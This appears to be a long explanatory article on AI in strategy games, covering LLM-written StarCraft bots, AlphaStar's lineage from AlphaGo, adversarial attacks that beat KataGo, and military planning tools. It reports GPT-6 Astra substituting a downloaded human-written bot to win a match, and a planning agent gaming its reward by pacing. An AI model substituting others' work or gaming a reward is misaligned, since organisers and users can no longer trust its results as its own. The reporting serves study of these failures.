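The overall scores make the bots look stronger than they are, because a bot that beat only the three demonstration bots would score 23. If the models in third to fifth place always beat those three, they won only about a fifth of their games against the ten competitive bots.

GPT-6 Astra won 7% of its games, or about 19 of 270, against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. These were the top three at the 2023 AIIDE contest, according to *AIIDE 2023 map tables by bot*. McPheeters notes that a real contest would be harder, because StarSkirmish uses only three maps, all for two players.

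Both the hour limit and how a model spends the hour matter. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, Sol and Argon began playing these opponents early, while their own bots were still losing. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

### The substituted bot

StarSkirmish also runs public matches, and in early October 2026 GPT-6 Astra entered someone else's bot in one. *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Astra had struggled all day against Claude and a human-written bot called Pluto before it downloaded Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and used its code. McPheeters removed the copied code and let Astra continue. A few hours later, he said the repaired bot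 could beat top entrants.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) described the model as frustrated. Frustration isn't needed to explain the incident, because using a stronger bot is an obvious way to win if nothing prevents it. The incident does show that a win in such a contest may be weak evidence of the model's own work unless the organisers inspect the code. In version 0.2 of the benchmark, the models had no internet access during their hour.

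### How far this is from AlphaStar

Beating the built-in AI is much easier than what AlphaStar achieved. AlphaStar's imitation network beat the Elite AI almost every time, long before AlphaStar reached Grandmaster. JEV-Star, which won at level 7, and Astra, which had perfect scores against Elite, could therefore still play far below Grandmaster level. Specialised programs had similar success in 2018, when Pang and colleagues' program regularly beat the strongest fair level and another program, TStarBots, beat levels that cheat.

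None of these tests put a language model or its bot against ranked human players. The match Elon Musk proposed for Grok 5 would have put a model against human players, but in a different kind of game.

AlphaStar also needed weeks of training and a huge collection of human games, whereas JEV-Star's models received no StarCraft training and StarSkirmish allows one hour of programming. The scores alone therefore don't show that language models are a worse approach. Huang and Xiao's results suggest that newer models are improving quickly, since Astra's bots beat a level at which Claude Fable 5's bots had lost every game.

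But language models begin an hour of programming already trained on enormous amounts of text and code, which very probably include StarCraft strategy guides and the source code of older bots. Their advantage over AlphaStar is that they can draw on such knowledge for many games. In Huang and Xiao's tests, GPT-6 Astra also wrote bots that won all 48 of their test games of Freeciv, a free version of the turn-based strategy game Civilization.

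### What the models do and what the code does

A win by one of these systems is partly a win for the software around the model. The division of labour differs between live play and bot writing:

| Difficulty | Live play | Writing a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning | The model sets goals, and code can hold it to them | The model works out a strategy while programming |
| Hidden information | The model sees only what its side can see and has to infer the rest | The bot has only the memory and scouting that the model programmed |
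| Modelling the opponent | Mostly untested, because the opponent is usually a script | The model can study opponents in practice games |
| Fast, precise control | Mostly ordinary code | The model writes the code, which runs at a computer's speed |

Language models help most with planning. GPT-6's plans included a pause in buying soldiers to afford a second base, a strategy that DeepMind's first StarCraft II networks never learned by trial and error. But its plans covered only the next few minutes, and code had to stop JEV from spending the money saved for the base. The models in Kim and colleagues' test did badly at preparing for expected attacks, so good general advice does not always lead to a workable plan.

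There is little evidence on how well models handle hidden information, and most of it is discouraging. StarWM predicted the enemy's side no better than a forecast that nothing would change. The bot with the wandering army could not search for unseen buildings until its model identified the problem and programmed a search. A better program can fill these gaps in memory and scouting, but neither case shows a model inferring what an opponent is secretly preparing.

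Bot writing could have its greatest advantage over AlphaStar in opponent modelling, because AlphaStar's network did not change between games. A language model can read the record of a lost practice game, identify what the opponent did and rewrite its bot to counter it. StarSkirmish's results on practice fit this idea, though more practice against strong bots might also produce a better bot in general. A test to distinguish these explanations would need opponents that change their strategy between games and a model that is allowed to revise its bot after each game.

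Live play mostly avoids control of individual units. When JEV had to steer them, it lost most of its battles, even though the game waited for it to act. A bot does not have this problem because it can give new orders many times a second, so its wins raise the same question of fairness as AlphaStar's games against MaNa.

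## Did AlphaGo's success carry over to real-time strategy?

AlphaGo's success could carry over to StarCraft in three ways. DeepMind might reuse the trained program (the system), the procedure for training it and choosing its moves (the method), or the lessons about AI that DeepMind learned from building it (the findings).

The AlphaGo system did not carry over at all. Its networks take a 19-by-19 board as input and rate 361 points, so they cannot process a StarCraft map or give a marine an order. DeepMind even had to train a separate copy of AlphaZero for each board game. Most of the training method did carry over, but AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level without the tree search that chose AlphaGo's moves. It is harder to judge whether AlphaGo's findings carried over, because researchers had never agreed on what those findings were.

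### Expectations before AlphaStar

DeepMind's Go team made the boldest claim, concluding in its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, that reinforcement learning alone was "fully feasible, even in the most challenging of domains". The company's StarCraft researchers had been more cautious. At BlizzCon in November 2016, Vinyals said they were "still a long way" from challenging a professional (PCGamesN, 2016).

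Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in the essay *AlphaGo, in context* (2017) that Go, though hard for people, is convenient for a computer. Karpathy listed seven conveniences, including the fully visible board and the large supply of recorded games, and warned that most problems lack them. A blog post in Communications of the ACM made a similar point: "Mastering Go is a great accomplishment, but it is quite far from everything." The post listed exploration, or finding good behaviour that a program has never tried, as one of several remaining obstacles.

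In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) objected to the claim that AlphaGo Zero had started as a blank slate, pointing out that programmers had supplied the rules and the tree search. They had also chosen convolutional layers, which recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. For Go they added a procedure that exploited the board's symmetry, but they left it out for chess, where a rotated position is not equivalent. DeepMind's earlier Atari program also used convolutional layers, but it had no built-in rules, symmetry procedure or tree search, and Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go.

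Marcus therefore read the Go results as evidence for building in the right structure. The same machinery would probably work for other two-player games with perfect information, no chance and separate moves, but perhaps not for other kinds of game. (Confusingly for later readers, the paper uses "AlphaStar" as a collective name for the Go programs, a year before DeepMind gave that name to its StarCraft program.)

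Weber, the founder of the first StarCraft bot contest, had made more specific predictions in March 2016. A program that could beat the best StarCraft professionals would need four advances:

- new ways of handling uncertainty about the state of the game
- new abstractions to reduce the number of choices
- new ways of keeping up with the "metagame", the strategies that are popular at a given time
- other AI techniques, such as hand-built decision rules, to handle actions in real time

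Weber also warned about "cheese", which is what players call risky all-in attacks meant to win immediately, and advised preparing for it by training against opponents of many skill levels.

People close to StarCraft were divided in early 2017 over AI's prospects in the game. David Churchill, who ran the AIIDE contest, told CNRS News that search guided by rules of thumb suited real-time games better than deep learning did. The StarCraft II professional Théo Freydière thought an AI victory quite possible, but wanted a limit on the AI's speed. Florian Richoux, one of TorchCraft's makers, said no deep-learning program could yet play a whole game, though DeepMind might surprise people.

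It did. In August 2017 DeepMind's networks still could not beat the easiest built-in AI, and 16 months later AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0.

### Scoring the forecasts

Machine learning researchers had also predicted when AI would succeed at StarCraft. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 of them in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo's match against Lee. Each respondent considered only some of the 32 milestones, and 24 people answered the question on StarCraft II. Their median estimate was six years, or 2022. The estimate for winning the World Series of Poker was 3.6 years.

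To meet the StarCraft milestone, a program had to beat the best human players at least half the time, playing from a video of the screen. Grace, Stewart and colleagues kept the task in a later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and asked when it would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

AlphaStar met neither condition in 2019. Korzekwa noted that even the version that used a camera received data about units rather than screen pixels. It also had not beaten the best players. Vinyals told reporters that probably 50 to 100 people could still beat it (Kahn, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*).

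By this strict reading, the researchers seem to have been slightly too optimistic, since no program appears to have met the milestone in public by the end of 2022. But the question was about what a laboratory could do, and DeepMind had stopped trying. Nobody knows whether another year of work in 2020 would have been enough.

If the wins in the first matches against professionals count, the researchers were instead about four years too pessimistic. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* tentatively dates superhuman play to 2018, the year of those matches. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) recombined the 2016 answers and found a 25% chance of success by mid-2020, 50% by early 2023 and 75% by early 2027. As a group, the respondents therefore gave a win by the end of 2019 less than a 25% chance, which is a reasonable forecast for something that only partly happened. But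 24 respondents are too few to show much about how well researchers can predict such things.

### The seven conveniences of Go

Karpathy's list is more useful than the dates because it can explain why some parts of AlphaGo carried over and others did not. For each convenience he lists, the table shows how StarCraft II compares and what AlphaStar did about it.

| Convenience of Go | In StarCraft II | What AlphaStar did |
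|---|---|---|
| The same move always has the same result | Nearly true of the game engine, but opponents are unpredictable | Learned from a very large number of games |
| Both players see everything | False | Kept a memory, and let the value network see both sides during training |
| There are few moves, all clearly separate | False, with about 10^26 possible commands | Built each command from parts |
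| A perfect simulator is available | True for training, false during a match | Trained on simulated matches and did not look ahead in real ones |
| Games are short | False, with thousands of actions | Skipped most frames and estimated the winner along the way |
| The result is clear and quick to check | True, though a game takes longer | Learned from wins and losses, as AlphaGo had |
| Many human games are on record | True | Imitated 971,000 of them |

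StarCraft II shares nearly all the features that made Go suitable for training. Software can play thousands of matches at once, every match ends with a clear result, and Blizzard had stored millions of human games. The features it lacks matter most for search, which requires a program to know the current position, list the plausible moves and work out what each one leads to. For AlphaStar, DeepMind kept AlphaGo's approach to training but dropped its search.

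Some of AlphaStar's solutions were quite simple. Mathieu and colleagues, who later trained new agents on human games, found that an average game lasts about 15,000 steps of the game engine. Counting only the steps where the player acted makes the game 12 times shorter, or about 1,250 decisions. AlphaStar shortened its games in a similar way. This makes a StarCraft match about eight times as long as a game of Go, rather than 100 times.

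It is less clear how much AlphaStar's memory helped with hidden information. Mathieu and colleagues trained an imitation agent with the same kind of memory as AlphaStar, and it won 70% of its games against the strongest built-in AI that does not cheat. An agent with no memory won 84%. An agent with a newer kind of memory won 89%, but only with twice as much training. A scripted opponent is a poor test of memory because it rarely hides anything surprising, so these results do not show that AlphaStar could have played as well against people without memory.

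### What AlphaStar kept, dropped and added

AlphaStar began as AlphaGo had, with a deep network that learned to imitate human players. It then improved by playing other programs, with a win or loss as its main reward, while a value network estimated who was ahead. David Silver, who had led the Go work, was also a senior researcher on AlphaStar, and Aja Huang and Laurent Sifre worked on both projects.

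Like the AlphaGo of 2016, AlphaStar learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had shown that a program could do without them, the finding DeepMind's Go team had stated most confidently, but this did not hold for StarCraft II. In DeepMind's short test runs, the version that learned without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in AI. The difficulty was exploration, as the post in Communications of the ACM had suggested. Random play almost never produces a working army, so the program has almost no good play to reinforce.

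Other programs have since learned strategy games without human examples, including OpenAI Five and the Generals.io program. But OpenAI Five received rewards for useful steps before the end of the game, and Generals.io has only one kind of unit. AlphaGo Zero's success without human examples therefore seems to extend to games with hidden information and real-time play, but not yet to one with StarCraft's full range of buildings, units and commands.

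DeepMind dropped tree search for StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that learning without a model of the game "sidesteps the difficulties of search-based methods due to imperfect models". If a search relies on a slightly wrong prediction of the next few seconds, it plans for a situation that never arises.

Giving up search also made learning harder. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's search usually found a better move than the network had proposed, so the network could learn from a correction at every move. Without search, a program has only the final result and must work out which of its many actions led to it. A 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with the researcher Eric Jang draws this contrast between AlphaGo Zero and language models, which may write more than 100,000 words or word fragments before learning whether an answer was right.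 AlphaStar had the same difficulty, and DeepMind used special learning rules and a huge number of training games partly to make up for the missing corrections.

Marcus was right that AlphaGo's methods would not be enough by themselves. AlphaStar also needed a memory, a way of building commands from parts, and a league of opponents. DeepMind fitted several of these to the structure of StarCraft, as Marcus would have expected. But in some ways AlphaStar had less built in than AlphaGo, because DeepMind did not give its network the rules of StarCraft or a procedure for looking ahead. AlphaStar's main components came from general research on neural networks, including the transformer, originally developed to translate text.

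Weber described the difficulties well but was mostly wrong about what would overcome them. AlphaStar handled uncertainty with a type of memory network from 1997. It chose among detailed commands rather than abstract ones, and it used no hand-built rules for acting in real time. Weber's advice about cheese comes closest to what DeepMind did, since the league was largely meant to expose AlphaStar to unusual attacks. DeepMind did not solve the problem of a changing metagame, because AlphaStar stopped learning before it played on the ladder.

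Some of the credit for AlphaStar also belongs to research unrelated to Go. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning was a known approach before AlphaGo, and programs had already learned to play Atari games using the score as feedback. AlphaGo's contribution is hard to separate from general progress in deep learning. Its clearest contribution was probably to convince a company that large-scale training on a single game was worth the money.

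### Search gets another try

In 2023, Mathieu and colleagues tested several learning methods in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a benchmark in which programs learn StarCraft II only from recorded human games. They used 1.4 million games by players in the top 22% of the ladder, totaling more than 30 years of play. One network had to learn all three races and ten maps.

One of the methods was the version of MuZero that played better with search during matches but collapsed when it used search in training. The table compares it with the other agents, and the last column shows how often each agent beat the strongest built-in AI that does not cheat.

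| Agent | Elo rating | Games won against the built-in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1380 | 88% |
| MuZero, without search during play | 1425 | 92% |
| Imitation, then extra training on the best players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Best method with no search at all | 1563 | 97% |
| MuZero, with search during play | 1578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar after its league training | 2968 | 100% |

MuZero with search ranked first among the new agents, but by only 15 points, so it should win about 52% of games against the runner-up. The runner-up first learned by imitation, then used the results of the recorded games to favour actions that led to wins. It was also faster because it did not search before acting. In Go, by contrast, search is a large part of why the best programs are superhuman.

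To find out why search failed in training, the researchers tried a smaller experiment. They trained a new network to copy the choices that search made, then let this network use search as well. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go by repeating this cycle. In StarCraft II, the cycle stopped working in the second round, when the new network played worse with search than without it.

StarCraft II and the restriction to recorded games could both be responsible. Results from Atari help separate the two. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) trained MuZero on recorded Atari games, with search during both training and play. MuZero scored about five times as high as an imitation network on one overall measure and 13 times as high on another. Learning from recordings therefore doesn't always prevent this kind of search from working.

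The likelier explanation is that learning from recordings alone works poorly when a game has as many possible commands as StarCraft. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so a large collection of recordings will show most of them in most kinds of situation. No collection can do that for 10^26 commands, and a program that cannot play its own games cannot correct its overestimates of the commands missing from the recordings. DeepMind has not published a test of MuZero learning StarCraft II by playing, so search might still help a program that learned that way.

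AlphaStar was about 1,390 points ahead of the best agent in the benchmark, so that agent would be expected to win roughly one game in 3,000 against it. This is not a fair comparison of methods, because AlphaStar used a separate network for each race and, according to Mathieu and colleagues, several orders of magnitude more computing power. But it does show how much AlphaStar gained from playing, since programs that learned only from human games, with or without search, fell far short of its level.

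### Did DeepMind buy the skill?

Two well-known essays from 2019 suggest opposite conclusions from results like these. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill at a game is poor evidence of intelligence. A system's skill depends on what its makers build in, how much it practices, and how well it copes with new situations. With unlimited practice, it can become as skilled as its makers want, even if it copes badly with anything new. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which people learned to beat within days of its public release. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks from limited experience.

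Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, took a more favourable view of such programs in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Researchers who wrote down what they knew about chess, Go or speech made quick progress and then fell behind, because computers kept getting cheaper. He thought search and learning were the methods that could grow without limit.

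On this view, it does not matter that AlphaGo cannot play StarCraft, because DeepMind could reuse its general way of turning computing power into skill. AlphaStar supports this view, with two qualifications. It used only learning, one of Sutton's two methods, and it depended on human games. Those games are data rather than rules written by experts, but they are still human knowledge.

In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked a question that captures Chollet's concern: when would a program beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played? They estimated that AlphaGo had played about 100 million games against itself, 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 Lee Sedol had played in his life. The median answer was 17.6 years, almost three times as long as for StarCraft. Researchers thus expected a program to master StarCraft, a much more complicated game, well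 before one could learn Go as efficiently as a person. That expectation looks sound so far, since AlphaStar reached its level through the equivalent of up to 200 years of play.

Chollet asked what a high score shows about a system, while Sutton asked which kind of research produces high scores, so both can be right about AlphaStar. Their views conflict over what should happen when the game changes or an opponent does something unusual. If training has given the program only a narrow skill, it should fail in ways that a comparably strong person would not. If general methods and computing power are enough, more of both should remove those failures.

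### When the maps change

StarCraft II is a natural test because Blizzard regularly replaces its ladder maps and adjusts unit strength. Professionals have to learn each new set of maps, and Weber had listed this as a challenge for DeepMind.

AlphaStar played its final test on only four of the seven maps because Blizzard had changed the maps a few weeks earlier and DeepMind did not retrain it for the three new ones. The ladder's rules allowed this because human players may also exclude some maps, though people usually exclude maps they dislike. A professional could play a reasonable game on an unfamiliar map the same day.

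This fits Chollet's argument but does not strongly support it, because DeepMind did not report how AlphaStar played on the three new maps. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have failed badly or played only slightly worse. The decision does show that retraining was too slow or expensive to be worth it for three maps. The original training had taken 44 days.

The method adapted more easily than the trained program. DeepMind used the same training for all three races, though they play very differently. Mathieu and colleagues then had a single network learn all three races on ten maps, from games that included a change in the rules. But when they retrained AlphaStar's imitation network to play every race, it won only 75% of its games against the built-in AI, compared with 82% for separate networks.

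OpenAI had to keep training OpenAI Five as Dota 2's rules changed, and the program learned additional heroes too slowly to be ready to play them in its matches.

In both games, then, the developers could adapt the program by retraining it, as Sutton's argument would suggest. But the programs could not adapt on their own within a few games, which is the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

### How amateurs can beat a superhuman Go program

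The strongest evidence on unusual opponents comes from Go. KataGo is a free program that uses the same basic method as AlphaGo Zero and plays far better than any person. For the 2022 paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could play unlimited games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

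The adversary won by steering KataGo into one particular mistake, not by being a better Go player. It let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounded the group. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save, and lost all of it. A competent human player would have seen the danger many moves earlier.

More search did not remove the weakness. The adversary could still beat KataGo when KataGo used ten million search visits per move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, also learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several other superhuman programs. The flaw probably comes from something these programs have in common, not from an error in KataGo's code.

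KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to the program's training. This helped against those attacks, but researchers could train new ones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes one case. After KataGo's developer added positions from two more adversaries in February 2024, researchers further trained an older adversary against the May 2024 version. It learned another ring attack, with a larger and more elongated ring, and won 56% of its games even when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move.

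That is well below the original success rate, so the defence made the attack harder. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Both defences helped against known attacks, but new adversaries beat them too.

These results favour Chollet's interpretation of AlphaGo. A program can play tens of millions of games, become much stronger than any person, and still fail to learn a general rule about when a group of stones is in danger. The results also suggest a limit to Sutton's argument, because more computing power made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove this weakness, and attackers can use more computing power too. However, Sutton's claim is about the long run, and a few years of attempts on one free program cannot settle it.

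Human champions might also have weaknesses that an opponent could find by practising millions of times against a frozen copy of them, but no person has faced such an opponent. Still, a person who lost a ring of stones this way would be unlikely to lose the next ten games in the same way, while a program that does not learn during play will repeat the mistake for as long as the opponent wants.

The main exploiters in AlphaStar's league made similar attacks from the start of training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. But the exploiters had limited time and started from the same imitation of human play. The work on KataGo shows that a program can resist every attack it has trained against and still lose to a new one.

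DeepMind released code and an agent trained by imitation, but apparently not the finished AlphaStar, so outside researchers have not been able to train an adversary against it, and its robustness is unknown. The AlphaStar team had found that self-play alone left weaknesses, and had added exploiters to fix them, three years before anyone demonstrated the same problem in Go. KataGo's defenders later had to add adversaries' games to their own training.

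## Does success in strategy games carry over to problems outside games?

When Buro and Furtak proposed RTS games for AI research in 2004, they promised that the work would be useful to armies. They called the games simplified military simulations and expected such simulators to become central to future battlefield decision support. They cited a forecast that 20% of the US armed forces would be robotic by 2015, and thought there was a good chance of building a strong autonomous command program within a couple of years.

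The second forecast was far too optimistic. No program reached professional level in a major RTS game until 2019, and AlphaStar did not command anything outside StarCraft II. The first forecast is harder to judge, because US forces flew many drones by 2015 but people steered them remotely. Outside games, AlphaGo's methods have since worked best on problems that, like Go, have a clear score and are easy to practice repeatedly, and military planning has neither of these features.

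### A battle plan tested in StarCraft II

Armies call a proposed plan for a mission a course of action. Staff officers usually draw up several and compare them before the commander chooses, which can take hours or days. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a paper by two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, presented a program that drafts such plans in seconds.

COA-GPT uses GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. The model receives short excerpts from army doctrine, the mission's aim, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position. It returns a summary of its strategy and one order for each friendly unit. The order is either to move to a point and fight whatever is in the way, or to attack a particular enemy. Software draws the plan on a map, and an officer can ask for changes in plain English.

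The researchers tested the plans on a StarCraft II map called Operation TigerClaw, where modified siege tanks represent the army's Abrams tanks. Sixteen friendly units must cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earns 10 points for each unit that crosses and each enemy destroyed, and loses 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge.

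For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and ran each plan ten times. Plans written from text alone, without human feedback, scored higher on average than the best reinforcement learning programs published for this map. The strongest of those programs had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. With human feedback, the best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below an expert who played the scenario with a mouse and keyboard. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did, probably because each unit received a single order at the start and kept to it.

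As evidence, the 50 runs are closer to five independent trials, because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic and ten runs of the same plan differ little. The human feedback also contained much of the plan. The researchers gave the same two instructions every time, and the second specified which bridge the scout should hold and sent the other ground units in two groups against the enemy's artillery. The improvement after feedback therefore shows mainly that the model could follow directions.

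TigerClaw also leaves out much of what makes StarCraft hard. Neither side had an economy. COA-GPT was given the position of every enemy unit, and those units stayed in place at the crossings, apart from one aircraft unit on a fixed patrol. A plan could therefore succeed without scouting or anticipating an opponent's decisions. Goecks and Waytowich listed an enemy commander with its own intentions as future work.

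COA-GPT ran on the game-research software that DeepMind and Blizzard released in 2017, but its method came from outside game research. It outscored programs that learned by trial and error, as AlphaStar had.

The U.S. Army has kept developing COA-GPT. Soldiers tried it from 17 to 29 July 2026 during a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, according to the army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Leaders could now draw on a shared map to show what they wanted. The army still described the program as an experimental testbed and gave no figures on how good the plans were.

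### Newer military planners

A project at the US Military Academy at West Point came closer to the way game programs learn. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) used reinforcement learning to look for a plan for a squad of about ten soldiers, who had to destroy an enemy squad in a simulated copy of a training village at Fort Irwin. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. Corbett limited the search to six hours because small units often have no more time than that to plan.

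Training took 3.8 hours with the standard settings. The agent's reward rose and levelled off, but its squad never destroyed the enemy. Corbett thinks the agent settled too early on a mediocre routine. The scoring could explain this. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, while each decision that brought the agent closer to the enemy earned 0.002. If the agent made a decision at each of an attempt's 5,000 steps, approaching could earn up to 10 points. A step away lost only 0.0008, so even pacing back and forth earned points overall. The agent averaged 7.75 points without a single kill, so it probably earned most of them by walking. DeepMind's first StarCraft II networks had a similar problem with intermediate rewards.

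Corbett tried four variations, and none produced a successful attack. Only one killed any enemies, averaging one per attempt, and it earned just 2.04 points. Corbett concluded that reinforcement learning alone is probably not enough for this job and proposed giving the agent the officer's own plan to imitate and improve on. AlphaStar also needed human examples, but it had nearly a million of them and weeks of training, while an officer has one plan and a few hours. The terrain, enemy and task also change with every mission.

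Language models do not need new training for each mission, and they have done better in some trials. In autumn 2025 the US Air Force gave AI tools from six companies the same planning problems as American, Canadian and British personnel. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of the people's plans. The people took about 19 minutes per plan, and the tools were up to 90% faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

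Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the human planners under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all the briefing data in advance so its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

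In an earlier Air Force experiment, one program took 10 seconds to do what took a person 16 minutes, but some of its plans overlooked important factors. For example, it proposed infrared-guided weapons in weather unsuited to them (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*).

Both experiments relied on experts' opinions of the plans, because nobody carried them out. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), mostly from the AI company Scale AI, tried to make such opinions more systematic in *MA-Bench*. Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Twenty language models then wrote briefs on what each situation required, before anyone proposed a solution. The planners listed 1,257 things a brief should include or avoid, and another language model checked the briefs against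 the list.

In one crisis, US forces are protecting Cuban civilians while staff officers prepare plans for regime change that the government has not approved. A good brief points out that mixing the two would support the claim that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion. One of the documents contains this warning, but a brief earns credit only if it includes the warning in its own analysis. Across all ten crises, the models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated and 33% of those they had to infer. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of all items right. About six in ten of the missing points were simply left out, so a brief could contain nothing false and still be poor.

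The benchmark contains no briefs written by people, so these scores cannot show how the models compare with a human staff. They suggest that the models are better at describing a situation than at predicting the decisions it will require, a weakness that would matter against a real opponent.

Armed forces may have stronger systems than these. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy keeps most technical details and test results from the public. Public sources do not show that anyone has built Buro and Furtak's strong autonomous commander.

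### Did games lead to AlphaFold?

DeepMind's best-known success outside games is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 its second version largely solved a 50-year-old problem in biology, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. DeepMind presents AlphaFold as a result of its work on games, and Moufarek and Bolton (2026) write in *From Atari to EVE Online* that it "applied these foundations".

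DeepMind's game projects and its protein-folding work had people in common. On a walk with David Silver after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, a film crew recorded Hassabis saying, "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding" (Fortune, 2020). Hassabis and Jumper date the start of the work to shortly after the match. Silver and Oriol Vinyals, who led the Go and StarCraft projects, later co-authored the main AlphaFold paper. The projects also all used Google's computers and relied on large neural networks. AlphaFold 2 used attention, the central mechanism in AlphaStar's transformer, but neither project got it from games research.

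AlphaFold learned differently from AlphaGo. It trained on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories, as IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaFold Proves That AI Can Crack Fundamental Scientific Problems* explains. It had no opponent and did not search through possible moves. Its training most resembles AlphaGo's first stage, imitation learning.

Games therefore contributed more to AlphaFold through experienced people, money and confidence than through a method. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) says AlphaGo's win in Seoul showed him the technology was ready for science. The win may well have led DeepMind to start AlphaFold sooner, but nobody can know whether the company would have attempted it without Go.

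Hassabis names AlphaProof, a different program, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search to prove mathematical statements written in a formal language. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal mathematics resembles Go in useful ways. The rules are exact, nothing is hidden, and software can check whether a proof is correct.

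### Compressing video with MuZero

AlphaGo's successor MuZero has been put to a more everyday use in video compression. An encoder sets how much detail to keep in each frame while keeping the whole file under a size limit. If it uses too much of that limit on a person talking in the first half, too little is left for fast sports footage in the second. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) treated these choices as moves in a game. The program picked one of 256 settings for each frame, and in training it ran 200 simulations with its learned model before each choice.

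The game had no opponent, so the researchers had MuZero compete with a running average of its own past results for each video and size limit. An attempt counted as a win (+1) if it beat that average and a loss (−1) if it did worse. Picture quality counted only once the program had stayed within the size limit.

Video files encoded with MuZero were on average 6.28% smaller than the standard encoder's at the same measured quality, in a test on 3,062 five-second clips. One of the system's developers told Fortune (2022) that it was running on most YouTube videos by February 2022. Google DeepMind (2023) reported a 4% saving on YouTube. According to Fortune, the US Air Force said in late 2020 that it had used an open-source version of MuZero to control the radar on a modified U-2 spy plane.

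The table compares the parts of AlphaGo that reappeared in these two successors.

| Part of the method | AlphaGo, 2016 | MuZero for video | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examples to learn from | Human games | None | Known protein structures |
| Trial and error towards a reward | Games against itself | Attempts to beat its own record | No |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | No |

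Video compression suited the method because it has most of the conveniences Karpathy listed for Go. There are few choices at each step, the result is easy to measure, and trying again takes almost no effort. Both direct descendants also build on AlphaGo and its tree search, which DeepMind had dropped for StarCraft II. AlphaStar's league does not appear to have a comparable use outside games.

### EVE Online and plans that last for months

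In May 2026 DeepMind announced a research programme on EVE Online, a space game from Iceland that has run since 2003. Thousands of players share one universe, where they trade, form alliances, fight wars and cheat one another. Tom's Hardware's *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions* puts its audience at 200,000 to 300,000 people a month. The studio, CCP Games, had just bought its independence from the South Korean company Pearl Abyss and renamed itself Fenris Creations. Google took a minority stake in the studio and DeepMind signed a separate research agreement, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised both companies.

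In August, Moufarek and Bolton named four abilities that DeepMind wants to study in the game:

- learning new skills continually without losing old ones
- remembering things for longer than today's models can
- planning over weeks, months or even years
- cooperating, competing and negotiating with many others

A StarCraft match ends within about an hour, and the next one starts from scratch. EVE Online's universe is persistent, so a player who betrays an ally may still face the consequences a year later, and there is no final result by which to judge who played well.

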